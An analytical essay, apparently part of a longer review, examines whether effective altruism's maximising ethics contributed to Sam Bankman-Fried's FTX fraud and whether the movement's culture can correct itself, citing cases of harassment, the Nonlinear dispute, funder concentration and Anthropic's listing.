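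Cowen then proposed a game with a 51 per cent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted to know that the two Earths wouldn't interact, and wondered how anyone could be sure of the odds, but he was willing to play in the pure hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that he would gamble the world into non-existence, Bankman-Fried answered that he might gamble it into "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

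Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, so playing another round always looks 2 per cent better than stopping. After *n* rounds, the expected value is 1.02ⁿ times the starting amount, and the chance that anything is left is 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds | Expected value (start = 1) | Chance that anything is left | Earths, if any are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
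| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 32 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 |

After ten rounds there is about one chance in 840 of having 1,024 Earths, and otherwise there is nothing. The average of 1.22 Earths comes entirely from that one chance. Under the rule, the player should never stop, because the expected value of another round is always 2 per cent more than what they already have. So a pure maximiser who can keep playing will almost certainly destroy everything, even though every choice was right according to the rule. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt the rule. A defender can reply that if two good worlds are twice as good as one, taking the bet is simply consistent, and that Bankman-Fried was consistent in this sense.

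A maximiser who accepts Cowen's game need not accept the same bet with money. The game doubles welfare directly, whereas a donor who doubles their money usually does less than twice as much good, because the best projects get funded first. Suppose the good done rises with the square root of the money. Doubling the money then multiplies the good by 1.41, and with a 51 per cent chance of winning, the expected good is only 0.72 times what the donor could do without betting, so a strict maximiser would refuse. Toby Ord made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2023. He thought Bankman-Fried's bets had negative expected value because the movement already had a surprising amount of funding, and that it was crazy to risk the movement's whole future for somewhat more money.

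Bankman-Fried seems to have thought that returns diminish much more slowly. He told Cowen that he could see ways to spend "billions a year" extremely effectively. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he predicted that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among the most successful and "maybe least successful", so he knew that most people who bet like this lose.

The game also doesn't show that a maximiser would commit fraud, because the player deceives nobody. But the player stakes the lives of everyone on Earth without asking them. Bankman-Fried didn't raise this in his caveats, which were only about whether the payoffs and odds were as Cowen described them. His indifference to other people's consent seems closer to what went wrong at FTX than his appetite for risk does, since plenty of people take huge risks with their own money without touching anyone else's.

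### Where he got the belief

Bankman-Fried did not get his utilitarian, expected-value reasoning from the movement. According to Ord, his parents brought him up thinking about utilitarianism before he had heard of effective altruism, and he was already committed to stronger versions of the ideas people now blame on the movement. He then worked at Jane Street, a trading firm, where estimating expected values is a large part of the job. Judge Kaplan said Bankman-Fried's habit of weighing gains against the chance of getting caught began "at least as early as Jane Street", as Coinage's *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years* recorded.

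There is better evidence that the movement rewarded him for it. Ord thought the movement had given Bankman-Fried a supportive audience, and that he might not have gone through with his plans if everyone he talked to had stared at him blankly. 80,000 Hours interviewed him a month after Cowen did and released the interview in April 2022 as *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good*. Six days after the bankruptcy, 80,000 Hours added a note to the transcript admitting that the episode had presented him "as a positive example", which it no longer endorsed. The host, Rob Wiblin, later published clarifications of his views on diminishing returns and risk aversion.

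Taking risks was also respectable in the movement's grant-making. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy would support work more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* criticises this policy as an invitation to fanaticism. The policy is quite sensible for a foundation, because if nine grants out of ten fail, the foundation has wasted its own money and nobody has lost their savings.

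### Whether the belief permits fraud

By naive arithmetic, stealing money to give to effective charities clearly does more good than harm. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 a life, a thief who took the $8 billion missing from FTX and spent it on malaria nets could claim to have saved about 1.45 million lives. The real number would be lower, because saving each life with nets would cost more at that scale, and Bankman-Fried didn't spend the money on nets. But a movement that teaches people to compare how much good a dollar does in different places needs to be very firm that they must not steal it.

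The movement had published advice that closely fitted Bankman-Fried's case. In 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which first appeared in June 2017, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd advised against seriously harmful careers even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. They contrasted an overpaid banker, who may be socially wasteful, with one who commits fraud, which they called impermissible. They gave several reasons that should persuade even someone who cares only about consequences. Such a person will probably overestimate the benefits and miss some of the harms, including harm to their own character. They should be especially careful when they stand to gain money, influence or status. And if they belong to a social movement, "your actions could tar the reputation of the whole group".

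But 80,000 Hours has since revised the article, and at least one of its clearest statements may be newer than 2017. The current summary warns readers against actions within a job that "seem very wrong from a commonsense perspective". An earlier version, which Giving Compass reproduced, doesn't include that sentence.

The article also has an exception that a determined maximiser could use. MacAskill and Todd's rough impression was that many people think a harm becomes permissible when the benefits are about 100 times larger. They suggested that people with more consequentialist views might accept 10 times, and people with stricter views might require over 1,000. These ratios work well enough for ordinary stakes, but any of them is easy to pass for someone who believes that a few billion dollars could noticeably reduce the risk of human extinction, and who counts all the people who might ever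 live. MacAskill and Todd added that real uncertainty calls for much more caution, but this safeguard works only on people who doubt their own estimates.

Some critics think earning to give already relied on the idea that the ends justify the means. A writer for the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, argued that anyone who recommends a career in finance as a means to doing good is using "the same style of argument", but accepted that effective altruists needn't approve of stealing. This proves too little, because almost everyone justifies some means by their ends, as surgeons do when they cut people open. The important difference is which means a person rules out.

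Karnofsky (2022) published *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* ten weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy. He wrote that he used to think the movement's core ideas were solid and only the community deserved criticism, but that he had changed his mind. He argued that maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have picked the right thing. Effective altruists, he wrote, are trying to maximise "good", which they disagree about and can't define or measure.

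Karnofsky applied this to honesty. He thought utilitarianism gave no clear answer on whether to exaggerate to bring in more donations, or whether to break a promise that had become inconvenient. Even if 80 per cent of the movement's utilitarians decided in favour of honesty and 20 per cent against, he expected the community to be unusually dishonest, and the dishonest fifth might then change the calculation for everyone else. He believed that members mostly had high integrity, "more despite utilitarianism than because of it", because they were reasonable people with mixed values. He worried that this might not last as the movement grew.

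A commenter replied that members face stronger pressures towards moderation. They want to be liked, most of them grew up with ordinary morality, and they are afraid of embarrassing one another. That seems right about most members, but it is less reassuring about a billionaire who surrounds himself with people who work for him.

On the day of the bankruptcy filing, MacAskill linked to Karnofsky's essay, along with passages from his own book and Ord's, to show that the movement had long opposed this sort of reasoning. The essay shows that a senior figure saw the danger. But Karnofsky's point was that the core ideas, taken alone, don't rule out such behaviour, so it is odd evidence to cite in the movement's defence. After the collapse, he said he would keep most of the essay but make one section less reassuring.

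### What moved him

The most direct evidence comes from Caroline Ellison. She testified in October 2023 that Bankman-Fried didn't think rules like "don't lie" or "don't steal" fitted into his utilitarianism, and that his belief had made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal over time" (Katersky, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says*). She had pleaded guilty and was awaiting sentencing, which gave her a motive to trace her crimes to his ideas. But she also testified that he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails if heads made it twice as good, which closely matches what he had told Cowen in public ten months before the collapse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Kaplan cited this testimony at Bankman-Fried's sentencing.

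Bankman-Fried's own lawyer, Marc Mukasey, pleaded for leniency on similar grounds, saying his client "makes decisions with math in his head", without malice. The prosecutor, Nicolas Roos, replied that this meant Bankman-Fried would do it again if he thought the mathematics justified it, according to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024). Kaplan seemed to agree, but added that "expected value" could just as easily be called cost-benefit analysis. He also rejected the claim that Bankman-Fried had meant to act altruistically, and thought he wanted political influence. Bankman-Fried had spent over $93 million on political donations and once put his chance of becoming president at 5 per cent, as Fortune (2024) noted.

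Critics who quote the judge on expected value tend to leave out his remarks about power. People can calculate expected value in pursuit of any goal, including their own power, and if Bankman-Fried wanted power, the movement's moral ideas explain much less. An altruistic motive would, however, account for his appetite for risk. A selfish person has little use for a tenth billion and good reason to protect the first, whereas someone who wants to solve the world's problems can always use more. But someone who wants political power might always have a use for more money too.

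Sam Bankman-Fried's own explanation doesn't settle the question. In November 2022 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in a private message whether the "ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. "Yeah," he replied, adding that it wasn't all a front but a lot of it was, according to Futurism. Many readers concluded that he had never been an altruist. But the two had just been discussing whether it is acceptable to do wrong for a greater good, so he may have meant that only his professed respect for moral limits was a front. On that reading he was a sincere maximiser who had pretended to have scruples, which is almost exactly what the critics say. His answer is weak evidence for either reading, because he had just been exposed as a liar.

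Ord and Wiblin leaned towards a more ordinary explanation. Financial scandals happen regularly without any moral philosophy, usually because of pride, shame, recklessness and hasty decisions. Bankman-Fried had become a billionaire very young, and people he respected looked up to him for it. He may have tried one last double-or-nothing bet rather than admit that the money was gone. Ord thought it might be a mistake to assume that Bankman-Fried's beliefs and his fraud must be connected because both were unusual. The blogger Hoffman went further and argued that FTX cheated its users in a way that is normal for cryptocurrency.

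This fits the summer of 2022, when Alameda was in trouble with its lenders, better than it fits the earlier years. Prosecutors dated the crime to 2019, when Bankman-Fried had no great fortune to lose and no collapse to hide. Greed, recklessness or a belief that the rules didn't apply could still explain that. More than one of these explanations may be true. Someone who badly wants to save his company will look for a reason why taking the money is all right, and Bankman-Fried already had one in his philosophy. It probably made it easier for him to steal, but the evidence doesn't show that he wouldn't have stolen without it.

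The movement's ideas also contributed in a way that doesn't depend on Bankman-Fried's motives. The idea of earning to give offered him a moral reason to go into trading, and the movement then helped to staff and fund Alameda. Without that, he might never have had an exchange to steal from. This doesn't make the advice wrong, since sound advice can occasionally help someone who goes on to do harm.

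### What members did, and whom they praised

The movement's ideas are certainly not enough to turn someone into a fraudster, since almost everyone in the movement heard them and defrauded no one. Some effective altruists had quit Alameda over Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics.

The movement's ideas could make fraud more likely even if almost every member is honest. If they raised a member's chance of committing a major fraud tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, then 99.99 per cent of members would still be innocent. Very few members have ever controlled other people's deposits, so most have never faced the temptation. Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, who both pleaded guilty, were also adherents, Fortune (2023) reported. But Bankman-Fried had gathered them around him, so they hardly count as separate cases. That leaves a sample of one company, which is too few to estimate a rate from.

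In response to the written warnings, the critics also argue that people learn what a group values much more from whom it praises than from its caveats. A student who joined in the spring of 2022 could have read 80,000 Hours' long article on harmful jobs, but was more likely to hear its interview with Bankman-Fried, the richest man in the movement, which had his "high-risk approach" in the title. The physicist Michael Nielsen observed in his notes on effective altruism that its standard definitions are inherently maximising, though many members advocate backing away from this. Karnofsky had noticed people who seemed to "show off" how little moderation they accepted. Ord had thought of Bankman-Fried as someone who would cut corners, and said afterwards that this perhaps should have been enough to make people much more careful.

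This answer is convincing about risk. The movement admired Bankman-Fried partly because he made such large bets, and people learn more from seeing who is admired than from reading a paragraph of qualifications. The answer is weaker about dishonesty, because people praised his donations, ambition and supposedly modest way of life, and the public evidence doesn't show them praising him for lying.

### A critique from before the collapse

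Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, accused the movement of "moral corruption" more than a year before FTX failed. *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (Crary, 2021) starts from an objection that economists and political theorists had already made, that effective altruists favour simple interventions with measurable short-term results and so neglect the political and economic institutions that cause suffering. Her example was Animal Charity Evaluators. Six of the eight farm-animal groups it recommended in 2019 worked mainly on better conditions within industrial farming. Defenders had replied that effective altruists can count institutional change among the consequences that matter.

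Crary thought this reply missed a deeper problem. Effective altruists try to judge from "the point of view of the universe", without attachments or a particular standpoint. In her view, people can't see what matters morally from there, because values are part of the social world and recognising them takes a developed sensibility. She drew on Philippa Foot, who held that helping others is one aim within morality, not an outside standard for judging all of it. Justice, or giving people what they are owed, is another aim, and the two can conflict. Crary denied that anything morally better is lost when justice comes first. On this view, there is no single quantity called "the most good" to maximise.

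She used "moral corruption" to mean that the movement gains from people who earn to give and in return leaves alone the economic system in which they make their money. She thinks that system causes much of the misery their donations are meant to relieve.

She didn't predict fraud, and her argument doesn't depend on it. She would have objected just as much to an honest FTX whose founder gave away every dollar he earned, so the collapse is no evidence for her central claim about capitalism or for her view of animal charities. It does lend some support to two of her other points. One is her complaint that effective altruists never asked how their donors came to have so much money. That question was well worth asking about Bankman-Fried, although she wanted an answer about global capitalism, and in his case an audit would have been enough. The other is Foot's distinction, which explains more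 simply than a list of hidden harms why FTX's customers were owed their deposits, whatever good anybody might have done with them. But ordinary morality explains this just as well, and one can accept it without giving up on comparing charities.

Crary (2023) didn't base her own criticism on the scandal. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she agreed with journalists that the movement had indulged rich donors without asking where their wealth came from, but she called this criticism "desperately incomplete".

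## Is the movement's culture too closed to correct itself?

Effective altruists correct their calculations fairly readily but have been much slower to correct one another, especially when the person at fault was senior or well liked. In the worst cases, their institutions acted only after someone had gone to the press or said they would publish. Critics blame the overlap between members' work and private lives, the small number of funders, and a membership drawn largely from one kind of person, and a few call the movement a cult.

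### Harassment in a small world

In February 2023, TIME reported seven women's accounts of misconduct in and around the movement, ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. It had interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts against messages from the time and with people they had confided in. Much of the alleged abuse took place in the San Francisco Bay Area, where members often worked, lived and slept together. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan said that men at informal gatherings tried three times in one year to recruit her into polyamorous groups, and shamed or pressured her when she declined.

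In the Bay Area, a woman who complained about a man might lose her job, her friends and her home, because he could be her housemate and also a friend of whoever decided on her next grant. Many of the women would speak only anonymously because so few people controlled the jobs. The movement's aims could also be used to excuse misconduct. A month later, Bloomberg reported on a woman whose peers dismissed stories of misconduct by male leaders as minor flaws beside the threat of an AI apocalypse, according to *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg News*, a forum post that quoted the article.

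One of TIME's examples comes from a shared house in San Francisco, where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. In late 2021 a woman accused the man who helped run it of sexual misconduct. His co-leader, who says he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, wanted him to step down. Both women say the other residents then turned against the co-leader. He denied both allegations and accused the co-leader of using them to take control of the house.

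The residents discussed this in a shared document. One guessed that between 1 and 10 per cent of people have committed sexual assault, and calculated a chance of "between 27% and 96%" that they were living with such a person. The arithmetic is right for about 31 housemates (1 − 0.99³¹ is 0.27 and 1 − 0.9³¹ is 0.96), but it gives the chance that at least one of 31 people picked at random is guilty. The residents had to judge one particular man, whom two women had accused and who eventually resigned.

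Julia Wise, who handled such complaints at CEA, doubted that the movement itself was to blame. She told TIME she had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, some about uncomfortable remarks and some much more serious, and asked how anyone could tell a community problem from "a Bay Area problem". Nobody has the data to answer that question. More than 6,000 people attended the movement's main conferences in 2022, so 20 complaints is not obviously a lot, but most victims of harassment never report it, and a team that people trusted would hear from more of them. Critics also object that women who speak up get a poor hearing, which could be true even if harassment is no more common in the movement than elsewhere. Outside investigators have since looked into two cases.

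### Owen Cotton-Barratt and the community health team

One of the women told TIME that an influential figure had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She said she was surprised to learn she would be staying at his home, and that he told her he had needed to masturbate before seeing her. Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *A statement and an apology*, identified himself as the man. He was a researcher and had sat on the British board of Effective Ventures until he resigned on 11 February, nine days before posting the statement.

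He said the incident had happened more than five years earlier, when he and the woman were friends experimenting with being unusually direct. He had suggested her for the job, he said, but had no part in the decision. He accepted that he had failed to see the power he had from being older and better connected, and that she had been in no position to tell him she was uncomfortable. He added that on four other occasions he had told someone he was attracted to them and now regretted it.

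Wise already knew about some of this. She belonged to CEA's community health team, which takes complaints from anyone in the movement, advises organisers and can keep people out of CEA's events. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills investigated Cotton-Barratt and the team, and the boards of Effective Ventures published their conclusions in 2024. They found that his advances had upset several women. Before some of the later incidents, Wise had told him his behaviour was inappropriate. In at least one case he had kept trying to contact a woman after she asked him to stop. He said this last finding confused him. The boards banned him from the charity's activities for two years from his resignation and required him to take training on sexual misconduct.

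They also found that the team had made important but unintentional mistakes. Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt's, and there was no procedure for handing the case to someone else. The boards had no clear evidence that the friendship had biased her, but she alerted the full boards only after TIME's article appeared. She had told two board members some of what she knew, but she told them as colleagues, one of Cotton-Barratt's and the other her own, and it didn't occur to her to tell them as board members. The case shows what can go wrong when the same few people each hold several roles.

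Wise had described her job in August 2022 as a "tricky balance" between protecting people from harm and not ruining someone's reputation over a complaint that might be wrong. Dealing with complaints privately seems a fair compromise when the evidence is thin, but it also means that women who complain about the same man never hear of one another, and only the person handling the complaints can see a pattern. A forum member asked under Effective Ventures' *EV UK board statement on Owen’s resignation* whether anybody would ever have investigated him without the article. Judging by the boards' own findings, probably nobody would have for a long time.

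Members argued at length about whether they were being too kind to him. One commenter, Hattie Caroll, pointed out that he had spent years hiring junior researchers and hosting workshops, often residential ones, where such mistakes are likely to recur. She worried that the warm reception of his apology would put off other women. Others found it condescending to suggest that people agreed with him because they liked him. A year later a former colleague vouched for his character, and another member replied that a man who charmed his male peers and harassed women would get the same testimonial. That is a good reason to give a friend's reference little weight here, and plenty of ordinary workplaces would have missed it.

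The community health team did change its methods. More than one person now looks at most cases, caseworkers hand complaints about their friends to colleagues, and a system flags separate complaints about the same person. Raus, a forum member, had called the boards' response "firefighting" and considered it too narrow for what looked like a cultural problem. Events at CEA have tended to support that criticism.

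Fran (2026) wrote in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* that in November 2024, while she was organising CEA's conferences, a male colleague sent several senior staff, including the chief executive, a document about her. It contained a sexualised description of her rape, an attack unrelated to her work. At least 11 people in an organisation of about 50 eventually had access to it. For nine months none of them did anything to protect her, and she learned of it only because one recipient told her. As she understands it, the community health team tried to step in and CEA told it to leave the matter to human resources.

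She complained in August 2025. Outside lawyers concluded the document was harassment, but CEA would not keep the man away from the events she ran, and she resigned. On appeal, a second investigator found that it was sexual harassment under British equality law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. He found no evidence that managers had recognised it as harassment and ignored it.

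Robinson, by then CEA's chief executive, apologised to her publicly and included himself among those at fault. He explained that staff had treated the document as a confidential complaint about a colleague's behaviour and, in concentrating on the complaint, had missed what else was in it. This is believable but not very comforting, because the people who were supposed to receive reports already had the document, so no reporting procedure could have helped. The colleague has since left, and CEA has hired an experienced HR manager and settled with Fran without asking her to stay silent. Most of this happened after the appeal and after she had told the board she would write about it, and she says she can't tell which of the two made the difference.

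### Nonlinear

In the Nonlinear dispute, members of the movement had no institution to hold an employer to account, so they tried to do it themselves. Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz, two of the founders of the charity Nonlinear, lived and travelled abroad with two employees, whom Ben Pace called Alice and Chloe. Pace had managed an office for people in the movement, and when the founders applied to visit, he heard that former staff were afraid to talk about the founders. He interviewed 10 to 15 people, spent 100 to 200 hours on the case and published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* in September 2023.

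He reported that neither woman had a legal employment contract with the charity, that they had tiny pay and little company apart from their employers, and that they had reason to fear retaliation. They also told him they had felt pressured into doing things they regretted, such as driving without a licence for months in a foreign country. He warned readers that he had looked for negative information rather than a balanced picture.

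Nonlinear said it disputed 85 of Pace's claims, and in December it replied with an appendix of about 200 pages. The founders said that Chloe had a written work contract, that they had recordings of the interviews in which they explained the job, and that her boyfriend had lived with them for two of her five months. They said the "illegal drugs" that Alice claimed they had asked her to carry across a border were legal medicines from a pharmacy. They also accused Pace of refusing to look at their evidence before he published.

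The two sides agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests. Both say the pay was $1,000 a month with living and travel costs covered. One side called this arrangement "tiny pay", while Nonlinear valued it at about $70,000 a year. Some $58,000 of that was room, board and travel, so about a sixth was money an employee could save. Nonlinear also confirms, in paraphrase, that Woods warned Alice that if Alice kept attacking her, Woods would tell her own side and it would end Alice's career. The founders call this self-defence against falsehoods, which it may have been. Still, it is hard for an employee to complain about anything when her bosses provide her home and social life and can also end her career.

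TracingWoodgrains (2023), in *Effective Aspersions*, asked members to imagine The New York Times spending six months collecting every bad story about effective altruism, and said Pace had treated Nonlinear in much the same way. Ordinary fact-checking with Nonlinear would have caught some of Pace's errors. The objection is fair, and his disclaimer doesn't fully answer it, because readers who allow for bias still can't correct a fact they don't know is wrong. But Nonlinear's founders say that damaging rumours had followed them for a year and a half before he published. During that time, nobody in the movement had both the job of hearing the two sides and the standing to decide between them.

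### Who pays for the movement

Members had warned about the movement's dependence on a few donors before FTX collapsed in November 2022, when one of the movement's biggest funders turned out to have been spending stolen money. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a paper arguing that a small group with unusual values had too much say over research on human extinction. Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that they had lost sleep, friends and collaborators over the paper, partly because colleagues feared that funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. She asked the movement to break up its big funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers and let members influence how the money was spent.

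In January 2023, about ten effective altruists argued in a long essay, *Doing EA Better*, that the movement mistakes agreement with its leaders for expertise, and welcomes small technical criticisms while ignoring those that threaten its donors or its basic assumptions. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers. Their fear is weak evidence for their thesis, since they may have misjudged the risk.

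The evidence that funders decide what gets done is firmer. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, stopped funding several small causes, including wild animal welfare and research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Nobody had shown that the work was ineffective. Moskovitz explained on the Forum that his energy and reputation were limited as well as his money, and that defending what he funded used up both. He was entitled to do this with his own money. But the people working on those causes had to find another donor or stop, however strong the movement's arguments about scale and neglect were.

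Letting members vote on grants, as some reformers want, wouldn't obviously be better. It would move power from one rich couple to several thousand people, mostly graduates in wealthy countries, without giving any more say to the people who receive aid such as bed nets.

Jacobin complained in November 2026 that effective altruists now mostly pay one another. Of the roughly $840 million in grants it counted from Coefficient Giving in 2025, nearly $490 million (58 per cent) went to long-term and existential risks, chiefly from AI, and about $150 million (18 per cent) went to global health and development. Jacobin argued that AI safety no longer counts as neglected, because Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. It also argued that the money mainly supports conferences, fellowships and think tanks for a privileged subculture.

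The shares are striking but were already going out of date. Coefficient Giving's new commitments to GiveWell's recommendations average $1.5 billion a year, ten times Jacobin's figure for global health in 2025. The point about Anthropic is also weaker than it looks, because investors in the company are mostly paying for more powerful AI. That spending makes the problem worse, so it doesn't make the problem any less neglected.

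The charge of self-funding is harder to dismiss, because insiders judge some of the results. Paying people in the field is not corrupt in itself, and cancer charities employ oncologists. But while people outside the movement can count nets and child deaths, those who judge whether a fellowship has made AI safer mostly come from the same field and often depend on the same funder. Where there is a second funder, it tends to belong to the same circle. Pace noted that Nonlinear had received $15,000 from Open Philanthropy and $599,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, who had lent Alameda its early money, provides most of that fund's money.

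### Anthropic's shares

The movement may soon depend on one company instead of one couple. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, wrote that the company now employs new billionaires and multimillionaires who are effective altruists, openly or otherwise, or are at least curious about the movement. Analysts expect the listing to add $15 billion a year to American giving, according to Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*. Only part of that will go to causes the movement favours, but a tenth of it would be more than Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

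The personal ties are also close. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and used to run Open Philanthropy. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors, though Moskovitz has said he moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle. At the end of October 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's AI models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained his reasons at length and disclosed that the communications staff of both organisations had seen the post before he published it.

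*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement has become entangled with the AI industry and is too ready to let machines inherit the future, so humanists should lead instead. The conflict of interest can exist even if nobody is greedy. Suppose an Anthropic employee plans to give away nearly all her shares. If a new law halves the share price, she can live just as well as before, but the charities she meant to support lose half of what she would have given them. Those charities, and everyone hoping to work for them, therefore have a reason to go easy on Anthropic and to find faults in laws that would slow it down.

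People in the movement reply that somebody will build advanced AI, and that it had better be people who worry about it. They may well be right, and many of them believed this before they had any shares. But it is also the easiest thing for someone with a conflict of interest to believe, and outsiders can't tell conviction from self-interest by listening to them. Outsiders would learn more if organisations with Anthropic donors publicly supported a measure that would cost the company a great deal.

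### An elite that spends on itself

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of present-day AI, described the movement in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) as "an overwhelmingly white male group" based mainly in Oxford and Silicon Valley. Her larger complaint was that the group had gained alarming influence over AI research. The description was accurate enough. In the movement's 2020 survey, respondents were overwhelmingly white and more than 70 per cent male. In the 2024 EA Survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities, roughly two thirds were men and three quarters were white. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures are only approximate.

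A lopsided membership affects what members notice, though it doesn't make the movement's conclusions false. The residents who treated an accusation as an exercise in probability, and the managers who read an account of a colleague's rape as an HR complaint, might have noticed more if more of the people around them had been through something similar. Fran's own director did see the problem at once and pressed for an outside review.

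For many outsiders, the obvious symbol of the elite is Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford bought with money from Open Philanthropy. Cotton-Barratt, who led the project while he sat on the board of the charity that bought the house, explained the purchase on the Forum in December 2022. He believed that people think better and form closer ties when they spend several days together, and noted that other fields, such as mathematics, have residential centres. He argued that buying was less extravagant than it sounded because the charity could sell the house later and get most of the money back. He had worried about how the purchase would look, but preferred to decide on its merits.

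Counting the house's resale value greatly reduces the estimated cost. Fifteen million pounds was about $19.5 million in the spring of 2022, enough to save some 3,500 children at GiveWell's figure of $5,500 a life. If the house kept its value, though, the real cost was the upkeep plus what the money could have earned elsewhere. At 5 per cent a year, those lost earnings come to £750,000, or about 180 lives a year by the same measure. The popular comparison therefore overstates the cost of each year of ownership roughly twentyfold, before upkeep and any loss on the sale, but a conference centre would still have to do a lot of good to justify forgoing 180 lives a year.

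Effective altruism asks people to consider what their comforts cost, so anyone could have seen, without a fraud or a lawsuit, that it should be careful about buying a manor house. The purchase went through because everyone who had to approve it already believed that the gatherings it would host were extremely valuable. Effective Ventures closed the project in April 2024 and decided to sell the house. By then the press had mocked the purchase for more than a year and FTX's money was gone, so it is hard to say whether criticism or lack of funds contributed more to the decision.

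### Is it a cult?

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once shared many of the movement's views, thinks its culture is too closed to correct itself. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) called the movement "a dangerous cult" that has done a great deal of harm, and warned that Anthropic's listing would bring it billions more. Several of the women who spoke to TIME also described something "cult-like".

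The word "cult" has fairly definite tests. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton proposed three in 1981: a charismatic leader whom members come to worship, coercive persuasion, and leaders' exploitation of members. Janja Lalich and Michael Langone, who study such groups, drew up a longer checklist that includes punishing dissent and cutting members off from family and friends.

| Test | Evidence that fits | Evidence against |
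|---|---|---|
| A leader whom members worship | Many members admired MacAskill and Bankman-Fried | Members criticise MacAskill by name on the movement's own forum, and nobody can give them orders |
| Coercive persuasion | Some women say they learned to distrust their own feelings as irrational | People join by reading and leave when they like, and most members live and work elsewhere |
| Exploitation by leaders | Senior men made advances to younger women who needed their goodwill | Members who pledge a tenth of their income choose the charity, and much of the money goes to strangers abroad |
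| Punishing dissent | Critics hide their names and fear for their funding | Organisers pay prizes for criticism, and members vote it to the top of the forum |
| Cutting members off | Two employees say one charity's founders told them not to spend time with their families | The founders deny it, and no such practice exists in the movement at large |

The movement as a whole fails most of these tests, and clearly fails the first and last. Some small groups within it, where a few people controlled someone's housing, income and social life at once, come closer to meeting them. Gopalakrishnan told TIME that members get used to "overriding these gut feelings because they're not rational". That is a real danger in any community that prizes argument, and it is worth taking seriously without calling the movement a cult. Torres lists Bankman-Fried first among the reasons to think the movement is terrible.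 He was a fraud, but he hid his crimes from the members, whereas a cult leader usually needs his followers to know what he wants.

### What criticism has changed

The blogger Scott Alexander published the best-known defence, *In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism*, in November 2023, a few days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. He complained that people seemed to remember only two things about the movement, Bankman-Fried and the OpenAI affair. He estimated that it had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly through charities like those that hand out malaria nets, and also cited its victories for caged hens and its early work on AI safety.

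The estimate of 200,000 lives saved is believable. GiveWell's donors have given more than $2 billion, enough to save over 360,000 lives at $5,500 each, though some of that money went to programmes that mainly do other kinds of good. If the movement has saved 200,000 people, that outweighs a great many embarrassments, and critics who never mention it leave out the most important fact. But a hospital can save thousands of patients and still protect a surgeon whom the nurses fear. Alexander was addressing whether the world is better off with effective altruism, and his answer is little evidence of whether the movement can deal with its own failures.

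The movement's habit of paying people to criticise it gives defenders better evidence on that point. A 2022 criticism contest attracted 341 entries and awarded $120,000, with one of the top prizes going to a detailed review of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model. Some entries touched on the movement's dependence on FTX, weeks before the collapse, and nobody acted on them. *Doing EA Better* later explained this by arguing that technical criticism is safe. Alexander had suggested almost the reverse in the summer of 2022, that sweeping criticism is the comfortable kind because everybody can applaud it and nobody in particular has to change.

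Both seem to be partly right. The movement tends to correct itself when a critic names an error that somebody has the power to fix and no strong reason to leave alone. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, a small research group, noticed that GiveWell's estimate for deworming pills assumed that the gain in a child's later earnings never faded, although the data suggested that it did. Without any newspaper's involvement, GiveWell agreed, paid the institute $20,000 and set about lowering its estimate. The correction improved GiveWell's model and only slightly embarrassed its researchers.

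Correction is much harder when the problem is a person's conduct. Gopalakrishnan took her post about harassment off the Forum after commenters called it bigoted against polyamorous people and harmful to the movement's work. Fran's post, three years later, received hundreds of upvotes and many messages of support, so the audience may have improved. But upvoting takes little effort, and by then she had been through more than a year of trying, two investigations and the loss of a job. Cremer's proposal to break up the large funders has made no progress, and Coefficient Giving is bigger than ever.

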